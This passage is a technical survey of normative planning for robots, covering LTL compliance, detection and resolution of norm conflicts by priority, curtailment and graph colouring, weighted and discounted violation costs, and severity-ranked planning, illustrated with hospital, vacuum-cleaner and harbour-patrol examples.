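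Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation has been or will be violated, are harder to accommodate. Suppose that the hospital forbids robots to enter the closed ward but requires any robot that enters to disinfect itself. Neufeld shows that a formula for full compliance makes the disinfection rule pointless, because a fully compliant robot never enters. A formula that also accepts violations followed by amends makes the ban pointless, because the robot may enter as often as it likes if it disinfects itself each time. This is acceptable for the privacy act, which was meant to let amends settle the matter. But the hospital wants robots to stay out and, failing that, to disinfect themselves, and a formula that only classifies runs as acceptable or unacceptable cannot express that preference.

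Neufeld concludes that LTL works well for safety constraints and some systems of norms, but that legal and ethical norms often require reasoning LTL does not support. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes Kasenberg and Scheutz's method as the only LTL-based one it surveys that explicitly deals with normative reasoning, but notes that the method handles only weighted norms that prescribe behaviour, not rules about what counts as what.

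The criticism is justified for an agent that must interpret a statute, but it matters less for a planner whose designer has already worked out what the norms require. Such a planner needs a reliable test of whether a course of action complies. LTL provides one, even for rules about order and memory, such as the washing rule, that no marking of the original states can express.

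## Detecting norm conflicts and settling them by priority

A test for violations does not help an agent choose when every course of action violates a norm. Suppose a doctor orders an urgent drug for a patient inside the closed ward. The robot is now obliged to take the drug into the ward and prohibited from being there. Its planner has to detect the conflict and then determine which norm takes priority.

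### Three kinds of conflict

Researchers use the word "conflict" for three situations. In an action-norm conflict, a norm interferes with the agent's task. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues define this as an action that contradicts one or more active norms, such as going to the bedroom while a ban on being there is active. The hospital robot faces such a conflict on every ordinary delivery while the ward is closed, because the quickest route goes through the ward. A single norm is enough to cause this kind of conflict, and the robot can often avoid it by taking another route.

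Krishnamoorthy and colleagues describe a norm conflict as a state that is prohibited and also obligatory or permitted under the active norms. For example, one norm obliges a robot to be in the bathroom while another forbids it. This description is too broad in one respect. Santos, Zahn and colleagues, in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, report the view that a prohibition and a permission are merely inconsistent, because the agent can respect both by not using the permission. The description also misses conflicts between obligations. A robot that has to be at both the pharmacy and the nurses' station at noon cannot comply with both norms, even though neither state is prohibited.

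Kasenberg and Scheutz use a definition that handles both cases, which Goble gave in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* (2009):

$$\text{Conflict}(\varphi, \psi) \leftrightarrow \mathbf{O}\varphi \wedge \mathbf{O}\psi \wedge \neg\Diamond(\varphi \wedge \psi)$$

Here $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that", not "eventually" as in temporal logic. Two obligations conflict if the agent cannot fulfil both. The definition covers prohibitions, which it treats as obligations to avoid something, but not permissions.

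Norms can also conflict over time or by chance, even when no single state is both required and forbidden. Suppose the drug has to reach the nurses' station within five steps while the ward is closed. The route through the ward takes three steps but violates the closure, and the route around it takes seven and misses the deadline. If staff might reopen the ward in time, whether the robot can comply with both norms depends on chance.

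### Normative explosion

Goble observes that conflicts between norms seem common, yet standard deontic logic rules them out. One of its principles is $\mathbf{O}p \rightarrow \neg\mathbf{O}\neg p$, which means that if $p$ is obligatory, its negation is not. Expressing both the doctor's order and the ward closure in this logic therefore produces a contradiction.

Even without that principle, the logic leads to normative explosion, in which one conflict makes every action a duty. Let $w$ stand for "the robot is in the ward" and $f$ for "the robot sets off the fire alarm".

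1. The order and the closure give $\mathbf{O}w$ and $\mathbf{O}\neg w$.
2. Two obligations combine into an obligation to do both, so $\mathbf{O}(w \wedge \neg w)$. Logicians call this aggregation.
3. A contradiction implies every statement, so $w \wedge \neg w$ implies $f$.
4. Whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory, so $\mathbf{O}f$. This principle is called inheritance.

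The robot therefore has a duty to set off the fire alarm. The same steps show that it also has a duty not to, so the logic gives it no guidance.

Weakening any of the principles behind steps 2 to 4 stops the explosion but also blocks reasoning that people want to keep. Suppose the robot must bring either tablets or syrup, and must not bring tablets. The natural conclusion is that it must bring syrup. That conclusion depends on combining the two obligations, so a logic without aggregation cannot derive it.

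To block the explosion, Kasenberg and Scheutz add a principle for conflicts in which one obligation is stronger:

$$\text{Conflict}(\varphi, \psi) \wedge (\mathbf{O}\varphi < \mathbf{O}\psi) \rightarrow \mathbf{P}\neg\varphi$$

If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ conflict and $\psi$ is the stronger obligation, the agent may leave $\varphi$ undone. For example, if the doctor's order is stronger than the ward's closure, the robot may enter the ward, but this implies nothing about unrelated matters such as fire alarms.

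### How a planner finds each kind

To find action-norm conflicts, the planner uses the transition function to find the states each available action could lead to, then checks the active norms in those states. At the pharmacy, "enter the ward" leads to a state that violates a norm, while "take the long route" does not.

The designer has to decide how likely an outcome must be to count as a conflict. If a one percent chance of skidding into the ward counts, the robot may have no acceptable way past an open ward door. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues check only the most promising next states. Looking one step ahead also misses dead ends, since a robot could enter a passage without any conflict and then have no way forward except through the ward.

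For conflicts between norms, a program can check whether their conditions overlap. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, use the example of placing a sensor on a grid. An obligation covers positions with $10 \le X \le 50$ and $5 \le Y \le 45$, and a prohibition covers positions with $5 \le X \le 60$ and $15 \le Y \le 40$. Their program makes three checks:

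- whether the two norms can refer to the same agent, role and action;
- whether some values of the variables satisfy the constraints of both norms;
- whether the periods in which the norms are active overlap.

Here the constraints overlap where $10 \le X \le 50$ and $15 \le Y \le 40$. This region contains $41 \times 26 = 1{,}066$ whole-number positions where the agent both must and must not put a sensor.

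An overlap does not always force the agent to break a norm, however. If the obligation is to place the sensor *somewhere* in its area, the agent can choose a position with $Y = 10$ and break neither norm. The conflict is unavoidable only if the agent has to place a sensor at *every* position. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that obligations normally mean "somewhere", but they assume "every" to simplify the presentation. A designer who copies the test unchanged will get false alarms for norms such as "deliver to any of the ward's entrances".

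When norms are sets of states, as in a normative MDP, a program can check for a conflict directly by looking for a state that violates neither norm. While the ward is closed and the drug order is active, the robot can be in any of ten positions. The closure makes the ward a violating state, and the order, written as an obligation to be in the ward, makes the other nine positions violating states. The norms conflict because every position violates one of them.

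A program can detect some conflicts only if it knows how the environment works. Santos and colleagues call these conflicts indirect. An order to hand a drug to the patient in bed 4 conflicts with the ward's closure only because bed 4 is in the ward. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a rescue scenario in which a commander has to evacuate stranded aid workers, but bad weather grounds the team's own helicopters. The commander needs another team's help, which requires sharing drone intelligence that a norm forbids sharing. An MDP's states and transitions contain some of this knowledge, but only if the designer has put it there.

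Detecting conflicts that depend on time or chance requires planning ahead. Kasenberg and Scheutz combine all the norms into one formula, $\Phi = \varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_n$, and use the product MDP to compute the highest probability with which any policy satisfies it. In the five-step delivery, the robot can satisfy either norm alone with probability 1, but if the ward stays closed, the probability of satisfying both is 0. Suppose instead that staff will reopen the ward after two steps with probability 0.6, and otherwise leave it closed for the day. The robot can wait two steps at the pharmacy, go through the ward if it opens, and still arrive on time, so the highest probability of satisfying both norms is 0.6.

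A probability below 1 does not prove that norms conflict. On the wet floor, the washing rule had a best probability of 0.95 with no other norm involved. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner cannot keep the rooms clean at every moment even when that is its only norm. A designer should therefore also compute the best probability for each norm separately and check whether one policy can achieve all of these probabilities. In the five-step delivery, no policy gives both norms a probability of 1, so the norms conflict.

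This calculation also finds conflicts among three or more norms, whereas every detection method that Santos and colleagues surveyed compares only two at a time. Suppose the robot must make three deliveries but has enough battery for only two. Any two of the obligations are compatible, so a pairwise check finds no conflict, even though the probability of fulfilling all three is 0. The drawback is the size of the product MDP. Pairwise checks need much less computation, with only 120 comparisons for 16 norms, and a designer can run them before the robot starts work.

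### Avoiding the conflict or narrowing a norm

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues' robot responds to an action-norm conflict by looking for a conflict-free state to move to. If it finds none, it can curtail the norm (narrow its scope) or violate it and accept the sanction.

On an ordinary delivery, the robot can avoid the conflict by taking the long route. This does not work for the drug order, because the obligation stays active wherever the robot goes. The robot can avoid that conflict only if it can fulfil the order another way, such as by handing the drug to a nurse at the ward door.

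Vasconcelos and colleagues worked out curtailment in detail. Their program removes the overlap from one norm and leaves the other unchanged. In the sensor example, it preserves the obligation, which has four constraints: $X \ge 10$, $X \le 50$, $Y \ge 5$ and $Y \le 45$. The prohibition should now apply only where at least one of these fails, so the program makes four copies of it and adds one negated constraint to each:

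- $X < 10$, which leaves a ban on $5 \le X < 10$;
- $X > 50$, which leaves a ban on $50 < X \le 60$;
- $Y < 5$, which is impossible because the prohibition only covers $15 \le Y \le 40$;
- $Y > 45$, which is impossible for the same reason.

The program discards the last two. The remaining bans cover 390 of the original 1,456 whole-number positions, which are exactly the positions outside the obligation's area.

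The designer supplies policies that determine which norm to curtail. Two come from law. Under *lex posterior*, the more recent norm takes priority, and under *lex superior*, the norm from the higher authority does. If no policy applies, the program curtails the norm it is adding. The program also keeps a history, because an exception could otherwise remain after the norm that justified it is repealed. When someone repeals a norm, the program can go back to the point before it added that norm and then add the later ones again.

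Curtailment can produce a very large number of norms. If a new norm conflicts with $n$ existing norms that have $c$ constraints each, the program may create $c^n$ copies. With ten such norms of four constraints each, that is more than a million copies. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since a new norm rarely conflicts with all the others.

For the drug order, the program could curtail the ward closure so that it exempts any robot carrying a drug for a patient inside. But once the robot hands over the drug, the exemption ends, so the robot violates the closure while still at the bedside. The exemption has to last until the robot has left the ward.

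The hospital also has to accept the exemption. Vasconcelos and colleagues' program maintains one set of norms for the whole system, so agents and authorities work from the same version. If the robot curtails the closure only in its own planner, it will plan as if there were no sanction, but the hospital may still fine it.

### Keeping the higher-priority norm

When active norms conflict with each other, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues have the robot comply with the highest-priority norm and violate the norms that conflict with it. The ward closure has priority 2. Suppose the hospital gives urgent drug orders priority 1, the highest:

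1. At the pharmacy, the program finds that the order and the closure are both active and conflict.
2. It removes the closure from the set of norms used for planning, because the order has the higher priority.
3. The planner uses the policy for the remaining norms, which takes the robot into the ward.
4. The order ends when the robot delivers the drug. The closure is now the only active norm, and the policy for it takes the robot out again.

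If the hospital had swapped the priorities, the robot would have stayed outside and the patient would not have received the drug.

The planner's calculation in step 2 also leaves out the fine for violating the closure, because the program combines only the sanctions of the norms it keeps. Until the delivery is complete, only the ordinary cost of each step therefore limits the time the robot spends in the ward. If two routes to the bed are the same length, but one passes twenty patients and the other passes two, the planner rates them equally. A hospital that closed the ward because of an infection would want the robot to serve the closure's purpose as far as it could.

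With more than two norms, the result can depend on the order in which the program compares them. Suppose a third norm, with priority 3, requires the robot to read a thermometer inside the ward every hour. If the program first compares the closure with the thermometer norm, it drops the thermometer norm. It then compares the closure with the drug order and drops the closure. Only the drug order remains, even though the robot could read the thermometer while delivering the drug. The program can avoid this by considering norms from highest to lowest priority and dropping a norm only if it conflicts with one already kept.

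### Choosing norms with argumentation and graph colouring

*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020), which began as a master's dissertation and appeared online in 2025, presents a method for larger sets of norms. It represents each norm as a point in a graph and draws a line between any two norms that conflict. A program then colours the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. No two norms of the same colour conflict, so the agent can adopt all the norms of one colour together, as long as all conflicts are between pairs.

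The basic algorithm, ColourResolve, scores each colour and keeps the norms of the highest-scoring one. The score can reflect the legal policies, including *lex specialis*, under which a more specific norm beats a more general one. The program scores a colour by counting how many conflicting norms each of its norms outranks. The version that Joyce tested also subtracts the number that outrank each norm. The printed formula for *lex posterior* favours the older norm, although the policy is meant to favour the newer one, so the formulas need checking before use.

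Joyce developed three extensions:

- ColourResolveComplete adds any norm that does not conflict with those already kept. Without this step, the program can drop a norm that conflicts with nothing, just because it has a different colour.
- ColourCurtail goes through the colours from best to worst and curtails each norm that conflicts with one it has already adopted. The agent ignores the curtailed norm whenever it can follow the preferred one. For example, a norm to work from 9:00 to 17:00 gives way to a lunch break between 12:00 and 13:00 but still applies for the rest of the day.
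- ColourCurtailComplete combines the two. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of norms, not counting the time for colouring.

The argumentation part treats norms as arguments that attack each other when they conflict. Joyce proves that the norms ColourResolve keeps are "admissible", meaning that they do not attack each other and they counter every attack from other norms. Because all attacks in this method are mutual, every norm counters its own attackers, so any set of norms without internal conflicts is admissible. The proof therefore shows that the kept norms are consistent with each other, but not that ColourResolve kept the right ones.

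A small example shows the difference. Suppose the hospital has five norms:

| Priority | Norm | Conflicts with priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take urgent drugs to patients, even in a closed ward | 2 |
| 2 | Stay out of closed wards | 1 |
| 3 | Stop to let stretchers pass | 4, 5 |
| 4 | Keep to the delivery timetable | 3 |
| 5 | Keep moving in corridors | 3 |

If the program colours norms 1 and 3 red and the others blue, red wins all three conflicts, and the robot delivers the drug. But the program could also colour norms 2 and 3 red and the others blue. Red then wins two conflicts and blue only one, so the program drops the most important norm because of an unrelated rule about stretchers. Completing the set does not help, since norm 1 conflicts with norm 2. DSatur, the colouring algorithm Joyce used, can produce either result because it breaks ties arbitrarily. Working down the list of priorities,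 as in the thermometer example, would always keep norm 1.

Joyce tested the two versions without curtailment on sets of 16 norms with random conflicts, running ten trials for each number of conflicts, and compared the results with published results for three methods by Oren and colleagues. ColourResolve kept more norms than dropping conflicting norms at random. When it chose the colour with the most norms, it kept about as many as Oren and colleagues' method of taking the largest conflict-free set. It kept slightly fewer when it used a ranking, but completing the set closed most of that gap. Oren and colleagues' best method, which selects the largest admissible set, kept more norms than either version.

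Joyce then ran 250 trials for each number of conflicts and scored the kept norms by how often they outranked the norms they conflicted with. Completing the set made no difference to this score. The norms in all these trials were numbers, with no robot or environment, so the results show how many norms the method keeps but not how an agent would behave. Joyce did not test the versions with curtailment, which are the most useful for a robot.

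### Ties, changing contexts and slim chances

A ranking cannot settle a conflict between norms that have equal priority or that nobody has ranked against each other. If two doctors order urgent drugs for patients at opposite ends of the hospital, both orders have priority 1, so Kasenberg and Scheutz's principle does not apply. The legal policies can break some ties, for instance by favouring the more recent order, but they can also conflict with each other, as when a junior doctor gives the more recent order. The designer then has to rank the policies as well. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead suggest giving numerical weights to norms of the same rank, so that the agent can keep the compatible set with the greatest total weight.

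A norm's priority can also change with the situation. For example, a rule against noise might deserve a high priority at night and a low one during an evacuation. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that priorities may depend on context and culture, and they planned experiments with people to determine them.

In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) let the ranking change from state to state. They rank objectives rather than norms, but the method would work for norms that the designer can express as rewards. In their simulated warehouse, a robot has to deliver packages quickly, avoid slippery tiles and keep out of narrow corridors where people are working. Speed comes first in normal areas, avoiding slips comes first near slippery tiles, and avoiding inconvenience to workers comes first in the corridors.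 If a state belongs to several of these contexts, a ranking of the contexts determines which one applies.

The planner computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere, then uses each policy only in the states where its context holds. The combined policy can send the robot in circles, for example when one context's policy directs it into a corridor and another's directs it back out. To detect this, the planner calculates for each state whether the robot has any chance of reaching its goal. If it finds a state with no chance, it recalculates the policies of the lower-priority contexts while keeping the higher-priority ones fixed, and includes more contexts until the problem disappears.

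Without this repair, the agent reached its goal in 88.4 percent of trials in an underwater simulation, 83 percent in the warehouse and 95.2 percent in a taxi simulation. With the repair, it succeeded in every trial. When the agent had to infer from ten expert demonstrations which context applied in each state, success fell to 97.2 percent in the underwater simulation, 96.4 percent in the warehouse and 62.8 percent in the taxi simulation. The program found no conflicts in these policies because it only looks for states with no chance of success at all.

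The method solves the planning problem, but people still have to rank the contexts. For example, a hospital would have to decide whether "night" outranks "infection control" when both apply. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that such rankings often depend on experts' subjective judgments and have ethical implications.

A strict ranking also lets a high-priority norm override a lower one even when the agent has almost no chance of fulfilling the higher one. Suppose a door inside the ward is probably jammed, so a robot that enters has only a 2 percent chance of reaching the patient but is certain to violate the closure. A planner that maximises the chance of fulfilling the top norm, and considers the next norm only to break ties, still sends the robot in, because the robot has no chance of reaching the patient if it stays out.

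One solution, which Alcaraz proposes, is a margin of tolerance: the agent keeps every action within a distance $\delta$ of the best one and uses the next criterion to choose among them. In Alcaraz's example, three actions have expected violations of 0, 1 and 0.2 and expected rewards of 10, 20 and 15. An agent that strictly ranks violations first chooses the first action. With $\delta = 0.3$, the third also qualifies, and the agent chooses it for its higher reward. The same rule could apply between two norms. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the robot would treat a 2 percent chance of delivery as no better than none, and would stay outside because of the closure.

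The designer has to choose the margin $\delta$, and small concessions can add up over a long task because the agent can use the margin at every step. The margin also lets the agent violate norms deliberately. In one of Alcaraz's simulations, a taxi with a tolerance of one violation took a short cut over the pavement to earn more reward, while a taxi with a strict ranking did not.

Alternatively, the designer could add a minimum chance of success to the order's activation condition, so that the order lapses when the robot is unlikely to fulfil it. Doctors could then see the limit in the norm and object to it. But a single limit will not suit every order. A 2 percent chance may justify entering the ward with a drug that could save a life, but not with a routine painkiller that someone has marked as urgent. Both orders have priority 1, so the planner could treat them differently only if each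 also had a number for how much it matters.

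## Weighing violations when not every norm can be kept

Kasenberg and Scheutz give every norm a weight, which is the penalty for ignoring it for one time step. An agent that cannot keep all its norms looks for the behaviour with the lowest total penalty. This lets it distinguish a brief lapse from a lasting one, even when it cannot comply perfectly.

### Suspending a norm for one step

At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for every norm, whether to keep or suspend it. To make suspension possible, Kasenberg and Scheutz modify the automaton that tracks each norm. If $q$ is the automaton's current state and $\sigma$ is the set of facts that are true in the agent's new state, the automaton moves as follows:

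$$\delta^{C}(q, (\sigma, \text{choice})) = \begin{cases} \delta(q, \sigma) & \text{if the choice is "keep", at no cost} \\ q & \text{if the choice is "suspend", at a cost of } w \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is the automaton's original rule and $w$ is the norm's weight. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this a conflict resolution automaton. When the agent suspends a norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as if the step had not happened.

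Suppose the hospital robot has left the isolation room and enters the pharmacy for an urgent drug without washing first. If it keeps the washing rule in force, the automaton moves from "must wash" to "violated" and stays there. If it suspends the rule, it incurs the penalty $w$ and the automaton stays in "must wash", so the robot still has to wash afterwards. In the plain product MDP, once the robot has broken the rule, it incurs no further penalty for ignoring it.

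The violation cost of a course of behaviour is the discounted sum of the weights of all suspended norms:

$$\text{Viol} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{i} w_i\, x_{i,t}$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is 1 if the agent suspends norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, describes the same idea without automata. Take the record of what the agent did and delete time steps until the rest satisfies the norm. The fewer steps one has to delete, the lower the cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that spends the next three steps in the pharmacy without washing pays $w(1 + 0.99 + 0.9801) = 2.9701w$.

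### Finding the cheapest policy

The planner combines the MDP with the modified automata of all the norms into a larger product MDP. Each state of the product MDP consists of a world state and one automaton state per norm, and each action consists of an ordinary action and a choice to keep or suspend each norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz also add a dummy state before the initial state so that the agent can suspend a norm that the initial state already violates.

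The planner then looks for accepting end components, the regions in which an agent can stay forever while satisfying the formulas. Within each region, it runs value iteration with the cost of suspensions in place of rewards:

$$C(x) = \min_{a} \sum_{x'} T(x,a,x')\left[W(x,a,x') + \gamma\, C(x')\right]$$

Here $x$ is a state of the larger product MDP and $W$ is the total weight of the norms suspended in that transition. The result is the lowest expected cost of staying in the region forever.

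The lowest-cost behaviour may leave out a state that a formula requires the agent to visit again and again. Kasenberg and Scheutz's basic remedy has the agent take a random action from the region with a small probability $\epsilon$, which guarantees that it visits every state but sometimes incurs more cost than necessary. In practice, they got better results by keeping only the lowest-cost actions and searching for accepting end components among those, which was enough in every domain they tried.

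A second round of value iteration covers the states outside these regions. States inside a region start with the cost already calculated, and all others start with the highest possible cost, $\sum_i w_i / (1 - \gamma)$, which is the cost of suspending every norm forever. If the agent cannot reach any accepting region from a state, that state keeps the highest cost, so the agent avoids it.

Some norms cannot be satisfied even by suspending them. Suppose the robot must eventually deliver a drug, but the patient has left the hospital. Deleting time steps from the record will not produce a delivery, so no region is accepting and the planner cannot rank the policies. The designer can avoid this by writing the norm as "the drug is always delivered". The robot must then suspend the norm, and incur a penalty, at every step until it makes the delivery.

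The planner does all this once, before the agent starts. While acting, the agent chooses between "keep" and "suspend" before it sees the outcome of its action, so an unlucky outcome can break a rule it chose to keep. For example, a robot on its way to wash may slide on the wet floor into the pharmacy. Because it had chosen to keep the washing rule, the automaton would now move to "violated". To prevent this, the agent reconsiders all its past choices after each transition and picks the automaton states that are consistent with its history and have the lowest sum of past and expected future costs. The robot therefore treats the slide as a step on which it had suspended the rule, and goes on trying to wash.

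The interpretation of the past with the lowest penalty can be an unnatural one. Suppose the robot spends one step in the isolation room, crosses the hallway, and then spends ten steps in the kitchen without washing. Suspending the rule for the ten steps in the kitchen would incur a penalty of about $9.4w$. But the robot can instead suspend it for the one step in the isolation room, for a penalty of $w$. The automaton then stays in "clean" throughout, as if the robot had never been exposed. A hospital that wants the penalty to reflect the time spent in clean rooms should record contamination in the state of the world and forbid a contaminated robot from being in an ordinary room. Every such step would then incur a penalty.

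### The vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on their simulated vacuum cleaner, which works in two rooms. A simulated person moves to the other room with probability 0.125 at each step and, in the first three scenarios, makes a mess with probability 0.2. As before, the norms' weights are 1 for clean rooms, 200 for avoiding damage, 40,000 for preventing injury and 5 for not interrupting. The discount factor is 0.99.

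In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot fully keep because the person keeps making messes. Each step of vacuuming uses 2 of the robot's 10 units of battery, and if the battery runs out, the robot stops working for good. Leaving the rooms dirty forever would incur a penalty of $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. The robot therefore vacuums for as long as it can and then docks to recharge, leaving the rooms dirty for a few steps.

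In the second scenario, the robot also has the norm against damage, and vacuuming its room would damage it because there is a puddle there. The puddle dries within three steps. The penalty for waiting is 2.9701, while the penalty for vacuuming is at least 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes there to clean it.

In the third scenario, broken glass on the floor damages the robot if it vacuums and injures the person each time they enter the room. Vacuuming immediately has a cost of 200. Leaving the glass for one step has a cost of at least $1 + 40{,}000 \times 0.125 = 5{,}001$, where 0.125 is the chance that the person walks in. If the robot never removed the glass, the expected cost would be about 260,000, because the person would return repeatedly. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass despite the damage.

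In the fourth scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person is on the phone. The robot needs one step to reach them, and the probability that they are still talking by then is 0.8. After the warning, the person can enter the room safely, so the robot can leave the glass there forever. The total cost is

$$5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96$$

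This is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

These tests are a proof of concept, with one person and at most four norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights themselves and judged the resulting behaviour reasonable. The tests therefore show that the algorithm acts on the weights it receives, but not that a designer could find suitable weights for a real home.

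### Problems with adding and discounting

Ignoring discounting, 40 steps of interrupting people carry the same penalty as one step of damage to the robot, and 8,000 carry the same penalty as one step of injury. The first trade-off may be acceptable, but few people would agree that enough interruptions can justify injuring someone.

Discounting limits this problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for suspending a norm forever is only 100 times its weight. Even if the robot suspended the other three norms forever, the penalty would be $100 \times (1 + 5 + 200) = 20{,}600$, which is less than 40,000, so no combination of lesser violations can outweigh a certain and immediate injury. A designer who wants one norm to take strict priority over another can make its weight more than 100 times as large.

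But the protection weakens when the injury is less certain or further away. A 50 percent chance of injury carries an expected penalty of 20,000, which is less than 20,600. An injury 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as one now. An injury 528 steps ahead, or about nine minutes if steps last a second, counts for less than one step of damage to the robot now, so the robot would allow the injury to avoid that damage.

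The discount factor can also change the decision for reasons unrelated to ethics. In the phone scenario, a factor of 0.995 would raise the penalty for leaving the glass forever from 100 to 200. Warning the person would then carry a total penalty of 203.98, so the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. A designer who adjusts the discount factor to make the planner converge faster may not realise that this also changes how the robot treats people.

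Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable, but they do it because the cost of a norm that the agent has to keep suspending would otherwise be infinite. They considered two alternatives. Planning only a fixed number of steps ahead is similarly short-sighted. Minimising the average cost per step accounts for the distant future but gives no weight to temporary violations, since any finite number of them adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps. They suggest that a hybrid might work better and leave it to future research.

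The penalty also depends only on how long the agent suspends a norm. The injury norm is a single formula about everyone, so injuring two people in one step carries the same penalty as injuring one, and a bruise carries the same penalty as a broken leg. The designer could write a separate norm for each person and each degree of injury, but every additional norm makes planning harder.

The method's time and memory requirements grow exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states, as in the plain product MDP, and the option to suspend the norm doubles the number of actions. Five norms give 32 versions of every action, one for each combination of "keep" and "suspend", and ten norms give 1,024. Kasenberg and Scheutz propose heuristics that select the norms likely to be relevant, and modular planning develops this idea. In 2025, Scheutz and Little wrote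 that these methods had formal guarantees but were feasible only in small domains.

Researchers still use weighted violations widely. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), an agent chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violated norms, given its beliefs about the facts and the norms. The agent makes a single decision and does not plan ahead. Under certain conditions, the problem translates efficiently into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which solvers exist.

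*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) says that weighting is the most common way to prioritise requirements in motion planning, but that a weighted sum cannot find some reasonable compromises. Suppose a robot can choose between three routes. One causes 10 minutes of noise and no delay, another causes no noise and a 10-minute delay, and the third causes 6 minutes of each. A hospital might prefer the third, but no pair of weights selects it. Weights of 1 and 1 give totals of 10, 10 and 12, and unequal weights always favour one of the first two routes.

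Kasenberg and Scheutz mention strict rankings as another way to express preferences between norms, but leave them for later work. A strict ranking of individual norms does not determine how the agent should compare combinations of violations.

### Severity levels

Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning* that adding up violations is often wrong in principle. In their example, a classification system treats one disclosure of a document at a higher level as worse than any number at a lower level. But if the punishment for disclosing a top secret document is ten times as severe as for a secret one, an agent that adds up punishments will conclude that ten disclosures of secret documents are as bad as one of a top secret document.

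Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, note that the law separates offences into levels, such as misdemeanours and felonies. Authorities determine the exact sanction only afterwards, when they know the circumstances. When an agent has to decide, it may know only that violating some norms is worse than violating others, so assigning precise weights would assume more knowledge than anyone has.

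This argument is convincing where institutions have such levels, although a leak of ten thousand secret documents could do more harm than a leak of one top secret memo. Gasparini and colleagues suggest that a later version could rank sets of norms, so that violating two lesser norms could be worse than violating a more important one. They do not work out how to do this without creating contradictions.

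Their main example is a team that protects a harbour with a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat. It has five norms:

| Norm | Requirement | Severity of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | A drone monitors the restricted area | lowest |
| O2 | If no drone is monitoring it, a helicopter does | middle |
| O3 | At least one agent intercepts an unauthorised boat | highest |
| O4 | If no agent intercepts it, someone reports it to headquarters | highest |
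| O5 | Drones do not reveal their location | lowest |

O2 and O4 are contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when the team has violated O1 or O3. The severities form a partial order, because the designer does not have to say whether violating O1 is worse than violating O5.

To compare two situations, a program ignores the violations they share. Let $V(w)$ be the set of norms violated in situation $w$. Then $w$ is better than $w'$ if two conditions hold:

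- $w'$ violates at least one norm that $w$ does not violate;
- for every norm that only $w$ violates, there is a more severe one that only $w'$ violates.

For example, suppose the drone intercepts a boat while the helicopter monitors the area. This violates O1, because the drone is not monitoring, and O5, because the interception reveals the drone's location. If the helicopter intercepts the boat and nobody monitors the area, the team violates O1 and O2. Both situations violate O1, but violating O2 is more severe than violating O5, so the first situation is better. It is also better than one in which the drone monitors the area but nobody intercepts the boat, even though that violates only O3.

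Gasparini and colleagues prove that these comparisons never form a cycle. A program can therefore assign each situation a rank. A situation gets rank 1 if no other situation is better. Otherwise, its rank is one more than the highest rank number among the situations better than it. In the harbour, full compliance has rank 1, violating O1 and O5 has rank 3, violating O1 and O2 has rank 4, violating only O3 has rank 6, and violating everything has rank 15.

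### Planning with qualitative rewards

A planner cannot simply use the ranks as penalties, because it would then add them up. Gasparini and colleagues show this with three histories, each a sequence of three situations:

| History | Ranks | Sum of ranks | Qualitative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1, 6, 1 | 8 | $-1 - 2\epsilon^5$ |
| $h_2$ | 4, 4, 1 | 9 | $-2\epsilon^2 - \epsilon^5$ |
| $h_3$ | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | $-\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon^3$ |

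An agent that minimises the sum of ranks prefers $h_1$, even though $h_1$ contains by far the worst situation. The qualitative reward avoids this by giving a situation of rank $r$ a reward of $-\epsilon^{\Lambda - r}$, where $\Lambda$ is the highest rank (6 in this example) and $\epsilon$ is an unspecified, extremely small number. Because $\epsilon$ is so small, no number of situations at one rank can outweigh a single situation at a worse rank. The planner therefore compares how often each history reaches the worst rank, then the next worst, and so on. It prefers $h_3$ to $h_2$, and $h_2$ to $h_1$.

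The planner uses a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents share one reward but each acts only on its own incomplete observations. Gasparini and colleagues call their normative version an N-Dec-POMDP. Finding the best joint policy is extremely hard, so they adapted an existing approximate method that builds policies backwards from the last time step.

They tried two ways of improving these policies. One replaces $\epsilon$ with an actual small number and solves a single linear program. This amounts to using weights that are very far apart, and the designer has no reliable way to know how far apart they must be. The other solves a series of linear programs. The first minimises expected visits to situations of the worst rank, the second minimises expected visits to the next rank without making the first result worse, and so on. The planner stops early, when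 it reaches a rank that the team cannot entirely avoid. A further heuristic, most-critical-states, concentrates the planning on situations likely to lead to severe violations.

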